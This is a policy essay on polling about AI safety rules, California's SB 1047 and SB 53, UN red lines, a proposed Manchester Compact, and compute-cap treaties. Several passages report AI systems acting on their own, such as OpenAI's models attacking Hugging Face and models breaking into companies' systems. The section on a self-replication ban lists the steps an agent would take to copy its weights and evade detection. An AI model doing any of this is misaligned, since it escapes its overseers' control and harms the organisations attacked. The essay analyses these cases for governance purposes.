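The most useful poll questions name a specific measure and include a drawback. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did this with a question about safety standards that might slow AI down. Gallup had people choose between keeping safety rules and developing AI as fast as possible. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) covers outside reviews and a federal power to block models. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) covers the widest range of measures, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked about a pause. The last two organizations are advocacy groups, so their choice of questions deserves extra scrutiny.

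| Measure | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | Quinnipiac University Poll, 1,202 adults, September 2026 | 86% for, 9% against |
| Independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment | Verasight, 1,690 adults, July 2026 | 89% for |
| Federal power to block a risky system | Verasight, same poll | 80% for |
| Keeping safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | Gallup, US adults | 80% for, 9% preferred speed |
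| Mandatory safety testing before release | AI Policy Institute, 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | 71% for, 13% against |
| National-security testing by government experts before release | AI Policy Institute, same poll | 59% for, 23% against |
| An immediate pause until safety is proven | Future of Life Institute, US adults, October 2025 | Just under two-thirds for |

The polls are less informative about liability. The AI Policy Institute offered voters a "no regulation" option that made users responsible for any illegal activity, and only 8 percent preferred it to mandatory standards. But voters may have objected to the lack of safety rules rather than to making users responsible.

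Support for a halt depends heavily on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. When asked about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, 63 percent preferred it to no regulation, but only 21 percent preferred it to mandatory standards. The Quinnipiac University Poll gave people four options, and 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47 percent chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Most people probably want somebody to control the danger and would accept a ban if it were the only option.

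Mentioning China changes the answers too. *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that 69 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important to stay ahead of China. *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Fortune, 2026) covers a poll of 2,140 adults taken the same week. Slightly under half called competing with China "extremely" or "very" important, while about eight in ten said this of keeping AI under human control. When a survey made registered voters choose, eight in ten wanted careful development and two in ten wanted to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, *Fox News Poll*, 2025). Many people evidently care about the race but care more about safety, at least when they aren't told how much of the lead they would be giving up.

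The "even if it slows down AI" questions are also a weaker test than they look. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 64 percent do. For them, slower AI is hardly a drawback and may be an attraction. A stronger test would mention something they would miss, such as a cheaper product or a new medicine.

Support for a measure can survive counterarguments. In a University of Maryland survey, a majority found convincing the argument that requiring companies to disclose how they train decision-making AI would be government over-reach, but 74 percent still favoured the requirement. However, an argument in a survey is much milder than months of opposing advertising.

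Poll summaries can mislead even when the numbers are right. The AI Policy Institute says that 70 percent of voters want states to keep some authority over AI. That figure combines the 20 percent who would always let states set their own rules with the 50 percent who would let them do so until Congress acts. But combining the same 50 percent with the 16 percent who would bar state rules altogether gives 66 percent who might accept federal law replacing state law. Members of Congress who want to override SB 53 could cite that figure if they passed a real federal law first.

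### Why popular measures can still fail

A poll counts every supporter equally, but a politician also has to consider how many people would change their vote over the issue. As an invented example, suppose 86 of every 100 voters support a rule and 9 oppose it. If 2 percent of the supporters and 30 percent of the opponents would change their vote over it, a politician who backs the rule gains about 1.7 votes and loses 2.7. The companies that would have to comply care even more, and they can pay lobbyists.

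Voters can broadly support regulating AI without making it a high priority. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, cites a 2024 YouGov poll in which AI came first among 40 industries that Americans wanted to regulate more. That ranking compares AI with other industries, so it doesn't show whether voters care more about AI than about health care or the cost of housing.

AI became a prominent issue in the 2026 midterm elections, but largely because of jobs and data centres. Claims Journal reports that voters blame data centres for rising electricity prices. Quinnipiac found that 72 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found only 49 percent opposed, but 30 percent of its respondents were neutral. Excluding them, 70 percent were opposed, so the two polls probably agree. A candidate can satisfy these voters by opposing a local data centre,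 without mentioning audits.

Voters who care about safety may not know which party to reward for it. Labow reports that 23 percent of adults trust the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trust the Republicans more, and 39 percent trust neither. A party that passed a strict law might therefore get little credit from voters, while AI companies would still blame it.

### How SB 1047 became SB 53

The vetoed bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. It mainly aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

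| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Publish and follow one that a third party can easily check | Publish and follow one, with the detail left largely to the company |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Dropped |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut its models down promptly | Dropped |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | Dropped |
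| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, with no need for anyone to be hurt | Usually within 15 days; most kinds require injury or enormous damage |
| Cloud companies | Must identify customers who buy enough computing to train a covered model | Dropped |
| Top penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Oversight body | A nine-member Board of Frontier Models | Dropped |
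| Whistleblower protection | Included | Kept |
| Risks from internal use | Assess them before use | Added: regular summaries to the state |

Under SB 1047, a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion to train could have brought a $100 million penalty, a hundred times SB 53's maximum. The larger penalty would have applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

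Much of the industry, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, fought SB 1047. Anthropic judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and it endorsed SB 53 a year later. Among researchers, Hinton and Bengio supported SB 1047, while Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) opens with a warning from current and former employees of frontier AI companies that loss of control could end in human extinction.

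In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", much as Bommasani and colleagues had argued that month.

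The blogger thezvi replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. SB 53 requires that too.

SB 53, the law that Newsom signed, doesn't address his main objection. It keeps the same computing threshold and adds one for revenue, so a small company with a dangerous specialised model is still exempt from most of its duties. This suggests that the burden on companies mattered more to the outcome than which models the law covered. In fairness to Newsom, a law that mainly requires disclosure is less likely to needlessly restrict harmless uses.

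Newsom's expert working group helped California move from a vetoed AI safety bill to an enacted law. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* says the law reflects the group's work and is narrower than earlier proposals, which included a "kill switch" and third-party audits. The group probably also made a second veto harder, since Newsom would have had to reject a bill based on advice he had asked for.

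The legislature passed both SB 1047 and SB 53 by wide margins, so it was never the main obstacle. SB 1047 passed its final votes by 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. SB 53, the weaker bill, passed by 59 to 7 and 29 to 8, according to PolicyRisk, so it did better in the Assembly but no better in the Senate. Both bills met more resistance as they advanced. SB 1047 had first passed the Senate by 32 to 1, and SB 53 had passed it by 37 to 0 before its author, Senator Scott Wiener, expanded the bill.

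### Did the most useful parts survive?

The parts that survived were mostly the least contested. Those dropped were largely the provisions that would have let an outsider examine a company, stop a release or impose a large fine. Later polls suggest that public opposition was not the reason, since 89 percent favoured independent review and 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch. Experts also rated outside audits among the most effective measures.

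Some of these losses matter more than others. The shutdown requirement was popular but would probably have added little safety, because the hard part is noticing in time that a model needs switching off.

Losing SB 1047's broad definition of an incident was much worse. The definition included the theft of model weights, or a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models fell outside SB 53. Under SB 1047, OpenAI might have had to report it within 72 hours, although it could have disputed whether the attack increased the risk of critical harm.

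The safety plan also lost the requirement that would have made it enforceable. Under SB 1047, the plan's requirements would have had to be objective enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had met them. An early draft of SB 53 called for companies to describe their testing "in specific detail", but the drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that this phrase disappeared from the bill's official summary.

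Dropping audits is easier to defend, because auditors and agreed methods are in short supply. But that is a reason to delay audits rather than drop them, and the draft with a 2030 start date had already delayed them.

A good argument for accepting the weaker law, SB 53, is that it has become a model for other states and a base for further laws in California, while SB 1047 achieved nothing because Newsom vetoed it. This argument works only if California strengthens SB 53, and the state has not yet widened the duty to report in response to the Hugging Face attack.

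### The case against strict rules

Opponents of regulation worry most about what people would lose. The AI Policy Institute favours regulation but fairly summarises their argument that AI is already speeding up drug discovery, widening access to medical and legal expertise, and helping small businesses do what once took a large firm. If a rule delays a life-saving drug by a year, the people who die waiting can't be identified, but their deaths are as real as those caused by an accident.

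The risk of delaying new drugs is a serious argument against long delays and broad bans, but a poor one against requiring companies to publish a safety plan or report a theft, since neither delays a drug. AI companies have kept releasing stronger models since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so a light law is evidently compatible with rapid progress. We can infer little from this about SB 1047, which could have blocked a release.

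Small developers have a different complaint, because compliance costs them as much as it costs a large company. If complying cost $5 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.025 percent of it, while one with $50 million would spend 10 percent. Large companies could therefore welcome regulation as protection from smaller competitors. The public is also suspicious of rules drafted by industry. Verasight found that 43 percent think such rules mainly benefit the companies, while 9 percent think they mainly protect the public.

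A size threshold answers most of this objection. SB 1047 exempted anyone who spent less than $100 million on training a new model. SB 53's main duties begin at $500 million in revenue, so the same $5 million would be at most 1 percent of a covered company's revenue. But the exemption leaves the gap that Newsom complained about. A threshold also doesn't stop large companies from shaping the rules, so legislators should be wary when a company supports a provision that costs it nothing.

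Open-weight developers had a stronger case against SB 1047. The bill barred a release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or many kinds of modified copy, would cause critical harm. Because nobody yet knows how to make the safeguards in a downloaded model permanent, the bill could have amounted to a ban on the open release of any sufficiently dangerous model. The bill limited this problem by applying the shutdown duty only to copies under the developer's control, and by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Even with these limits, the bill had a real drawback, which a government should accept only if it thinks the danger from such models is greater than the value of letting anyone study and adapt them.

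Another objection is that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the same dangerous systems will arrive anyway, and the United States will have less influence over how people use them. Trump has opposed slowing down for this reason. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reports similar warnings from some in the industry.

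The objection that safety measures would let China catch up has some force against a long pause by one country, especially if Chinese open-weight models are now as close behind as Anthropic says. It does not apply to measures that protect the lead, such as securing model weights from foreign spies. Most rules fall between these two, and opponents of a rule should have to estimate how much delay it would cause. A two-week delay for testing would matter only if the lead were about that short.

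### Who would do the work?

Every duty on a company creates work for the state, because officials have to read the company's reports and notice what is missing. In a Pew Research Center study described in the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*, 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence that their government could regulate AI, though 59 percent also had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly. Yet the Washington Examiner reports overwhelming support in political battlegrounds for a new federal AI agency. The two findings are compatible if people think that existing agencies can't regulate AI well.

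SB 1047 would have given California the beginnings of such a body. Its nine-member board would have included experts in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity, along with members from industry and the open-source community. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. The board would have approved yearly updates to the computing threshold. But it would still have needed staff, and the bill couldn't create specialists willing to work for a government salary. New York addresses the funding problem by making companies pay for its new office, but it still has to recruit specialists.

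A state with few specialists can still enforce some rules well. One official can check in a few minutes whether a company published its report by the deadline. But California was least equipped to enforce SB 1047's most powerful provision. To show that a model posed an "unreasonable risk", the state would have needed people who could out-argue the company's own scientists in court.

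## Are feasible measures enough, and can states agree on stronger ones?

A rule can be easy to enforce and still let a company build a dangerous model, so some people think it is a mistake to choose measures for their feasibility.

### The case against settling for what is feasible

When a measure passes easily, it is usually because it places little burden on people, so few object. The burden is often small because the measure changes little. California's two bills fit this pattern, since the power to block a release did not become law. These critics most fear that a company will build a system nobody can control, which it could do even while reporting every incident, passing every audit and guarding its weights perfectly. They therefore think that only a limit on developing the most powerful systems matches the danger.

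Two directors of the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, have given this argument some support. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes their letter of 29 November, which told the prime minister that there were "no known methods" for making a model reliably do what its developers intend. They also knew of no reliable evidence that today's techniques would keep more capable systems safe. If they are right, a company could apply every existing safeguard to such a system and still have no good reason to trust it. The Delphi panel likewise expected substantial risk to remain after practical precautions.

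*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that governments should first decide how much safety people need and then hold developers to it. Nuclear regulators work this way. They require an operator to show that an accident is extremely unlikely before starting a plant, and they don't relax the requirement if the operator doesn't know how to meet it.

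The weak point of the argument is that a strong measure removes no risk if no government adopts it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reporting law would remove 4 percent of the risk and has a 75 percent chance of passing, while a treaty would remove 80 percent and has a 2 percent chance. The expected reductions are 3 percent for the law and 1.6 percent for the treaty. If the treaty's chance rose to 5 percent, its expected reduction would be 4 percent, more than the law's. People can also work for both, so it matters a great deal whether passing the law makes the treaty more or less likely.

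Defenders of modest measures say they make a strict treaty more likely, because such a treaty needs officials who can read a training record, companies used to reporting their computing, and tests that several countries trust. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recalls that the Vienna Convention of 1985 on ozone committed its members to research and imposed no binding cuts. The stricter Montreal Protocol followed two years later. But Finke thinks AI moves too fast for states to copy that sequence, and wants restrictions in force while the research goes on.

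A modest law could also make a treaty less likely by letting politicians say they have dealt with the problem. California's record so far supports the defenders of modest laws, because the state has passed two laws on auditing since SB 53. But one state over one year is weak evidence, and none of those laws limits what a company may build.

Another reply is that feasibility changes, sometimes quickly. Finke notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Later in the same decade, states negotiated a treaty under which international inspectors visit their nuclear sites, a degree of outside control they had never accepted before. AI has had much smaller shocks. The White House Accord came two months after models broke into real companies' systems, and it is voluntary. Relying on a shock would also be reckless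 if the first serious one might be irreversible. This reply is best read as a reason to have a workable treaty text ready before anyone wants it.

### Red lines, from Beijing to Geneva

A red line is a use or behaviour of AI to be prohibited outright. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists from China and the West. A meeting in March 2024 produced a "Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence", which is listed in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). One of the statement's red lines concerned AI that can replicate or evolve without human oversight.

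In September 2025, two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award. It urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make sure they are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

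The organisers' own plan was less ambitious than that sentence. They wanted the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, to define a set of clear red lines. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would launch them. Even if every step had succeeded, a treaty would still have been under discussion at the end of 2026, not in force.

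Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Campaigners there asked for the official summary to include bans on, among other things, biometric mass surveillance and AI that increases the threat from biological weapons, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. The co-chairs instead reported four areas of "emerging convergence", none of which prohibits anything. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them as agreement that AI is promising but has wide effects, that countries have very unequal access to it, that human rights and children need protection, and that no government can govern AI alone.

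EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, found that the recurring theme in many governments' statements at the meeting was universal access to AI. The statements offered very little on how to keep AI from threatening peace or security. This is understandable, because a country with no frontier AI company may see more benefit in getting the technology than in restricting someone else's.

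The phrase "red lines" had also come to mean different things. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, António Guterres applied it to human rights and to keeping people in charge of decisions in courts, hospitals and policing. A government could support all of these aims and have no view on AI that copies itself, so counting everyone who favours "red lines" overstates the agreement on any particular one.

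In 2024 the leaders of the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. The promise is valuable, but neither country had to give up anything it wanted. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that the two governments had announced in May, with few details, that they would work together on AI guardrails. Asia Times then reported that frontier AI risks would top the agenda when the two presidents meet in September.

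### The Manchester Compact

The most prominent effort now under way is British. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that humans must always keep control of AI, and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
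2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can trust that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

The second and third guardrails resemble the measures that experts rated highest in 2024, and states could make them specific fairly soon by setting a deadline for reports and saying what the experts may see. The first is much harder, given the AI Security Institute's letter. Taken literally, it would rule out every frontier model now in use, but it can also be read loosely as an aspiration. The Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these may show which reading Britain intends.

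Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says the plan needs both the US and China. Getting both will be difficult, since Stan's *'Rise to this moment'* (2026) reported in September that Trump rejects the global rules Burnham wants. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), citing Politico, identifies pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable as further obstacles. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Britain intends to seek this agreement before passing its own AI law. If the talks stall, it could end up with neither an agreement nor a law.

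Governments will almost certainly miss the Call's deadline, which is less than four weeks away.

### Is the Call too vague?

Critics objected soon after the launch that the Call contained no red lines. Its main text lists dangers, such as engineered pandemics and mass unemployment, but examples of prohibitions appear only in the frequently asked questions. The critics said most of those examples had no clear trigger, and that a ban on AI that threatens many people's jobs would not look out of place among them. They also feared that different signatories believed they had endorsed quite different policies, which would cause conflict once anyone tried to write the rules.

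The organisers answered that the Call was a first step, and that scientists and diplomats would have to define the lines. They accepted that the behavioural lines have a grey area, but pointed out that there is no natural threshold for the acceptable risk of a nuclear accident either. Regulators chose a number, and having one mattered more than its exact value. A treaty could state the prohibition and let a technical body set and update the details.

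The organisers are right that a treaty can leave numbers for later, but states must first agree on what the numbers measure. The Montreal Protocol could revise its limits because it already had a list of substances and a unit of measurement. The critics are right that the signatures show many eminent people want some prohibition, but not which one. The organisers also report that the same six areas of risk came up at each of their workshops, which is useful but still far from a rule.

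### One red line, written out

A ban on self-replication is among the easiest to define of the examples on the Call's website, because copying is an identifiable action. The website's version would prohibit systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" without explicit human authorisation. Enforcing it would still require at least five definitions.

The first is the act, and it makes more sense to prohibit copying a model's weights than to prohibit the capability to copy them. Weights are files, and an agent that can operate a computer can copy any file it can reach, so a ban on the capability would cover too many agents. Lack of access is what stops most of them. The essay on the OECD's site suggests starting with clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable cases, then narrowing the gap between them.

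| Case | Would the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| An engineer tells an agent to back up its own weights on the company's servers | No |
| A user asks an agent to divide a job among eight more sessions of the same model | No |
| An agent told to keep a service running starts a copy on another company machine without asking | Unclear |
| An agent opens an account with its developer and pays for new sessions of itself | Unclear, because the weights never move |
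| A thief tells a stolen model to copy itself to rented computers | Unclear, because a human did authorise it |
| An agent copies its weights to a rented computer and starts them, though nobody asked it to | Yes |

The thief's case shows that "human authorisation" has to mean authorisation by someone entitled to give it. For an open-weight model, anyone who has downloaded it could be entitled to give it.

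To replicate, a model has to find its weights, copy them out, obtain another computer and start the copy. Testers should run all four steps together, since modest progress on each can nearly triple the final result. A model that succeeds at each step 70 percent of the time completes all four 24 percent of the time (0.7⁴), while one that succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time completes them 66 percent of the time. Testers also need many runs, because a model that succeeds 2 percent of the time has about a 36 percent chance of failing 50 times in a row (0.98⁵⁰) and so appearing harmless. And they need to learn whether a model copies itself unprompted, as well as whether it can when told to. The Call's website cites a 2024 Google DeepMind study in which the median forecast for AI able to replicate and spread across the internet was 2027.

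Those tests require someone to make a model try to copy itself, so the rule must permit some research. It could exempt tests in a sealed environment that the laboratory has declared in advance, although the break-ins of summer 2026 showed that such environments can leak. "Improving themselves" probably needs a separate rule. In December 2025, 76 experts discussed red lines at a closed meeting in London. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, they noted that companies already use AI to train and improve AI, so any limit on this will look arbitrary.

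Somebody also has to detect a breach. The developer can watch for large files leaving its network. Once a copy is running elsewhere, the company that owns the computers is best placed to notice, and the London meeting discussed making such companies keep logs of large AI workloads. But one copy may be a small workload, and it could look like any other customer's. A rogue copy of a popular open-weight model would be even harder to identify, because thousands of people run the same model legitimately.

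The response has to be ready in advance, because if every copy made one more each day, a single copy would become 1,024 in ten days. A useful rule would specify whom cloud companies must alert, how many hours they have to shut a copy down, and what the developer must do before it can release another model. It would also need to cover copies running in a country that never signed the agreement.

The rule's strength depends most on whether developers must prove compliance or regulators must prove a breach. The essay calls for developers to show before release that their systems will not break the rule, but acknowledges that developers of today's language models probably can't. If they can't, even a narrow rule about copying would in effect ban current frontier models. If regulators had to prove a breach instead, the rule would be much easier to accept, but it would apply only after a model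 had escaped. Governments should decide openly who has the burden of proof, because otherwise two states could sign the same text and interpret it in opposite ways.

### A treaty that limits training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 proposal, avoids the need for many of these definitions by limiting computing power. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap how much anyone may use to train a model, track AI chips to enforce the cap, and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence.

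Finke starts from a similar cap and works out how such an agreement might end. In this scenario, the NATO countries and China sign, while some states with weaker AI industries stay out. The US leads China by about seven months. The signatories can't switch off one another's data centres, so a state that cheats mainly risks its reputation. Finke also assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. The scenario depends mostly on that assumption, which the American government's present attitude does not support.

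The cap would slow AI without stopping it, as Finke acknowledges, because developers would keep finding better algorithms and training data.

### What could states check about each other?

A company that admits an auditor risks exposing its trade secrets, but a state that admits a rival's inspectors also has to worry about espionage. States would therefore prefer to check things they can count or see from outside.

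| | What states could check | What could escape them |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | How many the few leading manufacturers make, who buys them, and whether registered chips are where their owners say | Smuggled chips, and those sold before the register began |
| Data centres | Large sites, from their construction, their electricity use and inspections | Small sites, and work divided among many of them |
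| Training runs | Owners' records of how long each chip ran and on what job | False records, and training disguised as ordinary use |

Counting works well for missiles, which have one purpose. But the same AI chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions, so inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. Some researchers propose that states hold digital keys to each other's AI data centres, so that any state could stop the work there by withholding its key. Finke hopes for such a system but does not assume that anyone will build it.

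The lower the cap, the harder cheating is to spot. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but runs at 40 percent of that in practice. A training run of 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold, would take about 2,900 of these chips 100 days. With a cap ten times lower, inspectors would have to look for about 290 chips, which could fit in an ordinary commercial building.

The cap on computing power would have to fall as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, it falls by a factor of ten in about 27 months. States that wanted to hold AI at a fixed level would have to cut the limit tenfold that often, and inspectors would have to find smaller sites after each cut. The treaty would therefore be easiest to verify in its first years. The practical reason for restricting research too is to slow these improvements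 in algorithms, but research is the hardest thing to inspect because a new idea can be written down in a notebook.

### How would the agreement end?

States will hesitate to sign a limit that could last forever, because they expect large benefits from AI. Older treaties offer little guidance on when to end such a limit. Finke examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that specified how members would know it had achieved its purpose. They mostly covered what happens when a member wants to leave early.

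The 2025 proposal names conditions including expert consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored AI project. It doesn't quantify any of them, and experts who disagree about how large the danger is may also disagree about whether it has passed.

Finke compares several kinds of condition, and the ratings in the table are Finke's own judgements. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks the real danger, and verifiability is how easily everyone can tell that it has been met.

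| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom left to each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| A state withdraws, citing extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

Finke puts accuracy first, which favours progress on safety as the criterion for lifting the limits, but nobody can yet say how much progress is enough. A lack of incidents is easier to observe, but it would show only that the permitted models are safe. Someone could also cause an incident on purpose to keep the limits in place.

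The recommended agreement therefore postpones the question. It lasts five years, and its members set up an organisation at the start to propose conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions must cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members can't agree on them in time, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

A state could also withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as an outsider suddenly catching up. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build, so members could respond before the outsider overtook them. But a member that already owned enough chips for permitted work could start a forbidden training run as soon as the four months ended, and the others would have had little time to prepare.

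The five-year limit has a similar problem, because a member that wanted to resume the race could refuse every proposed condition and extension, then wait. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen group of members could be enough to move to the next phase. States could go further and let the cap continue unless a large majority voted to lift it. That would make the agreement much harder to end by waiting, but governments unsure about the danger would be less willing to join.
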